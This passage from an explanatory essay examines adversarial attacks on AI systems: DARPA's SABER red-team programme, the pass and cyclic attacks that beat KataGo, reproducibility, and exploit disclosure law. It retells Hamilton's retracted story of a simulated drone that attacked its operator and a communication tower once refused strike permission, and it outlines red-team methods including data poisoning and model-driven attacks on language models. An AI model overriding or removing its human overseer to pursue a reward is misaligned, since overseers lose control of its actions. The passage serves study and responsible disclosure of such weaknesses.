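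In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) then analysed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They found the early prototype unsafe even under favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies only in a straight line. This was a research prototype, not a system in service, but the result shows that proofs about single decisions can tell us little about the safety of a whole encounter.

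An intruder with a strategy would be much harder to cover. If it chooses every second for 40 seconds whether to turn left, turn right or fly straight, it has 3⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁹, possible paths. A verification program can handle many paths together, but the proof would also have to exclude some intruders, because a much faster aircraft determined to cause a crash could probably do so whatever the network advised.

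The rules of Go determine exactly what each move does, but there are far too many positions to check a program's replies to every legal strategy. Conversations and city streets don't even have the exact rules that a proof would start from. A simple limit outside the network, such as a checkout rule that blocks sales below cost, is easier to guarantee.

### Testing under battlefield conditions

In early 2025, DARPA, the agency behind Squad X, launched SABER, a programme to attack AI-enabled military systems in realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* gives the aim as building a model red team that can assess self-driving ground vehicles and drones likely to enter service within one to three years. DARPA says that attacks on AI "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings", which leaves the risks to these systems largely unknown. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage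 on the battlefield* (2025) adds that most earlier demonstrations were in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and could see inside the system.

This absence of demonstrations is a gap in testing, not a clean result. It could mean the attacks are impractical amid the dust, movement and confusion of a battlefield, or that nobody had seriously tried them. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a slide presentation for possible contractors, supports the second explanation. Bastian, an army officer who manages the programme, writes that the Pentagon had no testing ground for such red teams, no adequate tools for them and no proper guidelines for certifying them.

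Bastian's plan has two nine-month exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a vehicle that is driving itself across rough country. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Its effectiveness is

R = 1 / (aP + bT + cC),

where P is the fraction of its normal performance that the target keeps under attack, T and C are the time and cost of the attack on a standard scale, and a, b and c are weights that add up to 1. The red team is supposed to raise R by 40 per cent by the end of each exercise.

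A higher R does not necessarily mean a more damaging attack. Suppose the three weights are equal and an attack leaves a vehicle with 80 per cent of its speed, so P is 0.8. If T and C both fall from 1 to 0.5, R rises from 1.07 to 1.67. The red team would have comfortably exceeded its target without slowing the vehicle further. Cheaper attacks matter because more opponents can afford them, but readers would need to see the three components separately to judge how robust the vehicle is.

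SABER also covers much more than tactics, since the red team may break into computers, jam signals, corrupt training data and use physical methods such as decoys and camouflage. A high failure rate would therefore not show that an opponent could succeed through behaviour alone. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the red team will share its findings with the systems' developers, but that improving the defences is outside the programme's scope. The exercises could reveal weaknesses without testing whether a repaired system withstands a new attack.

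In March 2025, DARPA planned to begin the 24-month programme in early November 2025. On that timetable, the vehicle exercise would finish around the end of 2026 and the programme in late 2027. These planned dates are not evidence that the work has kept to schedule.

DARPA hopes to pass SABER's methods on to several organisations, including the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major US weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that removed about half of that office's staff. The smaller office may struggle to adopt new, specialised testing, although other parts of the Pentagon could take on some of the work.

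Outsiders may learn little about the results. SABER is classified at the Secret level, everyone at the exercises needs a security clearance, and contractors must get DARPA's approval before publishing anything. The secrecy is reasonable, since a published weakness in a military drone would help the people the drone is meant to be used against. But it means the public cannot treat a lack of reported failures as evidence that the systems passed.

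## Checking and publishing a reported exploit

Because SABER is classified, outsiders won't be able to check most of its results. The attacks on KataGo are much easier to check, because anyone can download the program and try the tactics on it.

An exploit is a tactic that reliably makes a particular system fail. To judge a report of one, readers need to know the rules, the victim's version and settings, the attacker's access, the computation spent, the number of games and whether anyone else got the same result. Wang and colleagues provide all of this information for the cyclic attack, in which the adversary captures a loop of KataGo's stones. The research team's website, FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*, identifies the exact KataGo network.

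| Question | Answer for the cyclic attack |
|---|---|
| Rules | Modified Tromp-Taylor, a set of scoring rules that a computer can apply |
| Victim's version | KataGo network b40c256-s11840935168-d2898845681 |
| Victim's settings | From no search up to 10 million visits per move |
| Attacker's access | Gray-box |
| Computation | 2,223 V100 days of training, then 600 visits per move |
| Number of games | 1,000 or more in the main matches, 50 against the deepest searches |
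| Reproduction | KataGo's creator and other Go players |

Leaving out the version or settings can make a narrow result look broad. For much of its training, the pass adversary, which gets KataGo to end the game too early, won more than 90 per cent of its games against both KataGo's strongest network and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. As the adversary specialised, its win rate against the older network fell to about 22 per cent, although it still beat the strongest one almost every time. A small increase in KataGo's search also lowered the adversary's win rate. With its most accurate method of predicting KataGo's replies, the adversary won 88 per cent of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move and 8 per cent when it used 16.

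The strength of a search can depend on the number of threads as well as the number of visits. In the matches at ten million visits, KataGo ran 1,024 search threads, which examine positions in parallel. A parallel search starts many lines of play before it has the results of the others, so it can be somewhat weaker than a search with fewer threads and the same number of visits. Wang and colleagues give the number of threads, so anyone repeating the matches can use the same setting.

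An adversary trained with much less computation than its victim did not necessarily win by exploiting a weakness, because it may still have had enough training to become a strong player. The cyclic adversary's training took 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's, but KataGo learns unusually efficiently. After only 513 V100 days of training, it beat ELF OpenGo, a program that had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals. The adversary therefore used more than four times as much computation as KataGo had needed to reach a superhuman level. The fact that a novice could beat the adversary is better evidence that it won by exploiting a weakness.

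Readers also need to know how the researchers picked the adversary they report. Wang and colleagues tested snapshots from throughout the adversary's training in matches of 50 games. If 20 snapshots each had a true win rate of 50 per cent, the best score among them would be about 63 per cent on average, through luck alone. The main results come from matches of 1,000 games or more with the strongest snapshot, so luck affects them much less.

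The paper also discloses that, during training, the researchers swapped by mistake the bonus points that White receives on 8×8 and 9×9 boards. Those two sizes made up 5 per cent of the training games, so the error should hardly affect results on the full board, but readers can judge this only because the researchers reported it.

### The dispute over the scoring rules

The research first appeared in 2022 with only the pass attack, and some Go players objected that KataGo had lost on a technicality. The computer rules left the adversary's scattered dead stones on the board. Two human players would have removed them before counting, and KataGo would have won easily.

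Readers argued about this at length in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional Level Go AIs*, an online discussion of the research. One commenter pointed out that KataGo is meant to play and analyse Go for people, who would be annoyed if it didn't pass in a won position. In the commenter's view, the program had behaved well because it did what its users want, even though it lost under an artificial scoring system. The commenter later added that the situation was less clear than it had first seemed.

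Kellin Pelrine, who later became the team's Go expert, was also sceptical. In a Reddit thread that xutw21 started, Pelrine asked whether KataGo could have learned in training that it had to capture dead stones. It could not have learned this if every training game had used a more human version of the rules. Pelrine suspected that the attack exploited the way KataGo's developers had documented and implemented the rules more than it exploited the model.

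Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under rules it had trained with. KataGo trains under many sets of rules, and its network receives the current set as part of its input. The set used in the experiments was at least as common in training as any other, but David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimated its share at only a few per cent, or 10 to 20 per cent counting nearly identical sets. The researchers had switched off an optional feature that makes KataGo pass more readily to suit human opponents.

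The experiments used area scoring. One of the researchers said in the online discussion that KataGo would have lost the published games under every version of area scoring it has ever supported. The researcher also noted that KataGo avoids the mistake when it searches a little further, so it can apply the rule.

Another commenter accepted most of this but doubted that training had taught KataGo to avoid the trap. Programmers had written the rule into the software, and a search can discover the danger by trying a pass. But such positions may have come up too rarely in self-play for the network to learn to recognise them without searching. The commenter compared KataGo to a driver on a road full of lifelike models of children, where one in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver might hit a real child, but this would not show that driving lessons are inadequate, because preparing drivers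 for such a road would take attention away from more common dangers.

The comparison explains well how a network comes to have this kind of weakness, but it does not make the weakness harmless, because an opponent looks for the rare situations that a system misjudges. If someone were placing models on roads to cause accidents, drivers would need the extra lessons. The critics had a stronger case that the practical stakes were low. Few people run KataGo with so little search, and a human opponent would normally agree to remove the dead stones.

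The cyclic attack avoided the issue, because captured stones leave the board under human rules too. FAR AI explains that the team had patched KataGo's passing rule to keep their adversaries from getting stuck on the pass trick. A later commenter in the online discussion concludes that KataGo's blunder in the new games resolves the concern about technicalities. Pelrine also won on the KGS server under ordinary human playing conditions.

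### How the claim changed between versions

Anyone who cites the Go research has to say which version they mean, because the reported win rate differs between versions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, by Wang, Gleave and colleagues, reported a win rate against KataGo with search of above 50 per cent in the version for a 2022 workshop on machine-learning safety, and above 80 per cent in the version for a workshop on deep reinforcement learning the same year. The 2023 paper has a new title and reports a still higher figure.

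| Version | Victims, according to the title | Win rate without search | Win rate with search | How the adversary wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety workshop, 2022 | Professional-level | Above 99% | Above 50%, "near-superhuman" | KataGo ends the game too early |
| Reinforcement-learning workshop, 2022 | Professional-level | Above 99% | Above 80%, "near-superhuman" | KataGo ends the game too early |
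| Paper, 2023 | Superhuman | Above 99% | Above 97%, superhuman | KataGo makes serious blunders |

The last column shows that these figures come from different attacks, so they do not show one attack steadily improving. The 97 per cent figure is for the cyclic attack, which neither workshop abstract mentions. Quoting it to defend the pass attack confuses the two results, as does dismissing the 2023 paper because of the scoring rules.

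The two "near-superhuman" figures are also hard to interpret because neither abstract gives the number of visits KataGo used, which would have been much more useful than the label. The 2023 paper estimates that KataGo becomes superhuman at 128 visits and finds that the pass adversary could not exploit it at 32 or more. The earlier adversaries or search settings must have differed from those in the final paper.

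Both workshop abstracts describe the work as, to the researchers' knowledge, the first successful attack of its kind on a Go program at the level of a top professional. The 2023 paper omits this claim from its abstract, describes Timbers and colleagues' attack on AlphaZero as concurrent work, and adds Pelrine as an author.

### Who has repeated the attacks

Wang and colleagues list several confirmations from outside the team. Wu confirmed that KataGo was vulnerable to the pass attack. Wu and many other people in computer Go confirmed the cyclic attack. Other programs that played the adversary on the KGS server showed the same weakness, and human novices beat the adversary. People outside the team also carried out the cyclic attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

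The list comes from the researchers, but Wu has also described tests of looped positions first-hand, and Wu had little reason to exaggerate a fault in KataGo. An error in the team's software might have explained the wins if they had all come from running the team's own adversary, but the confirmations also include wins by hand against a different program.

None of the listed confirmations repeated the adversary's training, which would take thousands of GPU days. The figures for the compute used therefore rest on Wang and colleagues' own records. They have published their code with instructions, so others could repeat the training. Tseng and colleagues later trained similar adversaries, but their evidence is not fully independent because Tseng and Pelrine also worked on the earlier paper.

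For most purposes, the weakness matters more than how hard it was to find, and it is easy to check. A sceptic can load the named network on a home computer, set up a looped position from a published game and see what KataGo does. Failing to reproduce the weakness would also be informative, because the sceptic could make sure that the network and settings were the same.

### Closed systems and withdrawn versions

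Exploits against AlphaZero are harder to check than exploits against KataGo because DeepMind has not released AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues attacked a private copy, and Wang and colleagues could only estimate that copy's strength by linking it to human players through chains of published match results. For example, if AlphaZero beats a weaker program by a known margin, and the weaker program has a rating against people, AlphaZero's rating can be estimated from the two results.

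Different chains gave very different ratings for AlphaZero. One through a Go program called Pachi gave 3,813 Elo points, on a world rating list whose top player had 3,845. A more cautious version of the same calculation gave 3,419, roughly the level of a top-100 player. A chain through GnuGo, a much weaker program, gave 3,174, around the top 300. By the usual Elo formula, a player at the highest of these ratings would score more than 97 per cent against a player at the lowest. The researchers also relied on private assurances from Timbers and colleagues that their copy matched the original AlphaZero. Even if the attack's reported win rates are correct, outsiders can't tell from them whether the AlphaZero it targeted was superhuman.

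Outsiders can send messages to a commercial language model but cannot keep a copy of it, so once the company changes or withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it. If a new version resists a reported attack, the report may still be correct. KataGo's developers keep their old networks online, which let Wu establish that the weakness behind the gift attack was older than the training on loops.

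Some tests use a version of the system that the public never had. The shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, for example, ran on a model with fewer safeguards than the ones ordinary users get, so readers could not have reproduced the result, even immediately. The best substitute for access is a complete record of the conversations, including failed attempts, which would let readers count how often a tactic worked and check the attacker's account. Readers still could not test a rival explanation, because that requires running the system again under changed conditions.

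### The drone that attacked its operator

The public often learns about military tests only through anecdotes, such as the one about the Marines who evaded the Squad X detector. A DARPA official remembers that test. In 2023, however, a story about a simulated drone test spread worldwide even though no such test had taken place.

At a London conference in late May, Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story about an AI-powered drone that attacked its operator. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the claim to a summary of the two-day event by its host, the Royal Aeronautical Society. In the story, as PolitiFact's *US Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* recounts it, the drone's task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human made the final decision on each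 strike. Training had taught the drone that destroying the sites was the preferred result, so when the operator refused permission, it attacked the operator. After further training taught it not to do this, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

News organisations picked up the story on 1 June. South China Morning Post's *US colonel backtracks on claim that AI drone killed human operator* reports that Hamilton then said the simulation had never happened. On 2 June, the society added a notice to its summary, explaining that Hamilton had admitted he "mis-spoke" and now described the simulation as a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. The War Zone's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* also quotes Hamilton as saying that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated".

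The original account left out almost all the details a reader would need, including the software, the simulator, the reward and the number of runs. It was convincing because the speaker, Hamilton, was the Air Force's head of AI testing and should have known what it had tested. His seniority justified taking the story seriously enough to ask for the records, but not believing it without them.

Hamilton also said that nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. This may well be true, because trained systems do sometimes find unintended ways to earn their reward. But plausibility doesn't establish how often something happens, or whether it would happen at all with a particular reward and simulator. Even a real test with this result would not have shown that an enemy could exploit the drone, because nobody in the story is trying to make it fail. The fault lies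 in a reward that gives more weight to destroying missile sites than to obeying the operator.

### Whether to publish an exploit

Publishing an exploit lets developers repair the system, other researchers check the claim, and users decide how far to rely on the system in the meantime. It also gives a working method to people who could not have found one themselves.

In Go, publication had both effects. Wang and colleagues gave Wu records of their adversary's games to use in training KataGo. In December 2022, after an early version of the research had appeared, the training began to include looped positions. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 119 of 2,050 games (5.8 per cent) against a new network that searched 11 positions per move. The training worked against the known attack, but a retrained adversary soon got round the defence.

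Pelrine also used game records to learn how to attack. The attack works on other programs too, which complicates the case for telling only the developer of the program the researchers tested, because a repair to KataGo does not protect Leela Zero or FineArt. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could develop a method on an open system, where they can practice freely, and then use it on a closed one.

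Whether publication does more good than harm depends largely on how fast a repair can follow. Suppose a weakness costs users r₀ a month while only a few attackers know about it, and that the developer would take T₀ months to repair it. After publication, more attackers know, so the monthly cost rises to r₁, but outside help and public pressure may shorten the repair to T₁ months. Publication then reduces the total loss if

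r₁ × T₁ < r₀ × T₀.

If keeping an exploit secret would lose $2,000 a month for 24 months, and publishing it would lose $20,000 a month for two months, publication is slightly better because it loses $40,000 rather than $48,000. If nobody knows how to repair the weakness, publication does not bring a repair sooner and mainly adds attackers. It could still help if users respond by limiting what the system may do, for example by requiring a person to approve its payments.

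The calculation leaves out the value of the knowledge to other researchers, which was the main benefit in Go. At worst, an attacker could use the cyclic attack to win some games, so the researchers had little reason to hold it back, even though nobody could fully repair the weakness. It would be much harder to decide whether to publish a tactic that made a widely used shopping agent empty its users' accounts.

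Telling the developer about an exploit privately first can speed up the repair without increasing the number of attackers. This works only if the developer acts on the warning, and a developer who expects the flaw to stay secret has less reason to hurry. Computer security researchers therefore usually warn the developer before publishing.

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, adapts this practice to AI and separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, must give malicious people real help in causing harm soon, and must have a specific, feasible repair. Transluce tells developers about these before the public. Most problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards count as behavioural flaws. The policy also aims to protect Transluce's freedom to publish and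 to keep developers under pressure to fix problems.

By these tests, neither Go attack is a security vulnerability. The pass attack has a specific repair but does almost no harm, and the cyclic attack has no complete repair. The forged board papers in the newsroom are harder to classify. They caused real losses, but a price limit at the checkout would change the shop without making the model harder to fool. Requiring a specific repair suits software bugs better than tactics, because a developer can often block one version of a tactic without removing the underlying weakness.

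### Classification, terms of service and legal risk

Sometimes researchers cannot choose whether to publish. When officials classify the results of a military test, only people with a security clearance may see them, and anyone else who was present can be prosecuted for passing them on. This secrecy protects a system whose weakness would take years to repair, but it also prevents the kind of outside checks that exposed the confusion over the scoring rules in Go and the missing experiment in Hamilton's talk. People who rely on a classified result must have it checked by a smaller group, who may all share the same assumptions.

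Researchers who test commercial systems must agree to the company's terms of service, and the company can close their accounts or sue them if they break those terms. According to *Safeguarding Third Party AI Research*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness. They did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to national security. Wang and colleagues did not face these restrictions because they ran KataGo on their own machines. But someone studying how shopping agents respond to lies may depend on an account that the company can close halfway through the experiment.

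In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish research that follows agreed rules. Software security researchers have voluntary protection from many companies, established norms for reporting flaws, and some legal protection from the US Department of Justice. The signatories argued that researchers studying the safety of AI systems had none of these, in a comparison quoted by the Federation of American Scientists.

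CyberScoop reports that in 2022 the US Justice Department announced it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The policy guides prosecutors but does not change the law, and companies can still sue. It is also unclear how well the policy covers research on adversarial tactics. Persuading an AI shop agent to give away its stock may not count as security research, because it doesn't involve breaking into a system, but it may still breach the terms of service.

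Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a broader remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), which the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers* summarises as a call for protection for outside researchers, a standard way to report flaws, and shared infrastructure to coordinate the response. A standard report for an exploit like the cyclic attack could require the version, settings and number of games from the start, which would have prevented some of the confusion over "near-superhuman" search. Coordination would help when several systems share a weakness, since the person who finds it in one program may not know whom to tell about the others.

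By the end of 2026, parts of this proposal existed in voluntary form. In January, HackerOne (2026), a company that runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organisations that adopt it authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and give the testers legal protection. CyberScoop reports that it also covers research on unintended behaviour, which is closer to the study of tactics than traditional security work. However, it can't protect researchers from organisations that haven't adopted it.

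Evaluators have begun to set rules for themselves too. Transluce wrote its disclosure policy to fit AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for independent evaluations. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find. This makes an evaluator's behaviour more predictable for developers, but it does not give the evaluator a right of access or protection from lawsuits.

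New legislation had not filled the gap. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), an August post on the Disclose.io blog, examines ten US state bills on the most advanced AI models. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers, and none contains a safe harbour for AI-assisted security research. One of them, Michigan's HB 4668, requires large developers to plan for "a cyberattack conducted by or assisted by a foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model.

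A developer preparing for that risk might block anyone who uses its model to probe another system, including researchers with permission to do so. This would especially hamper the search for exploits, because some of the most effective attacks on language-model defences use one model to write and refine messages to another.
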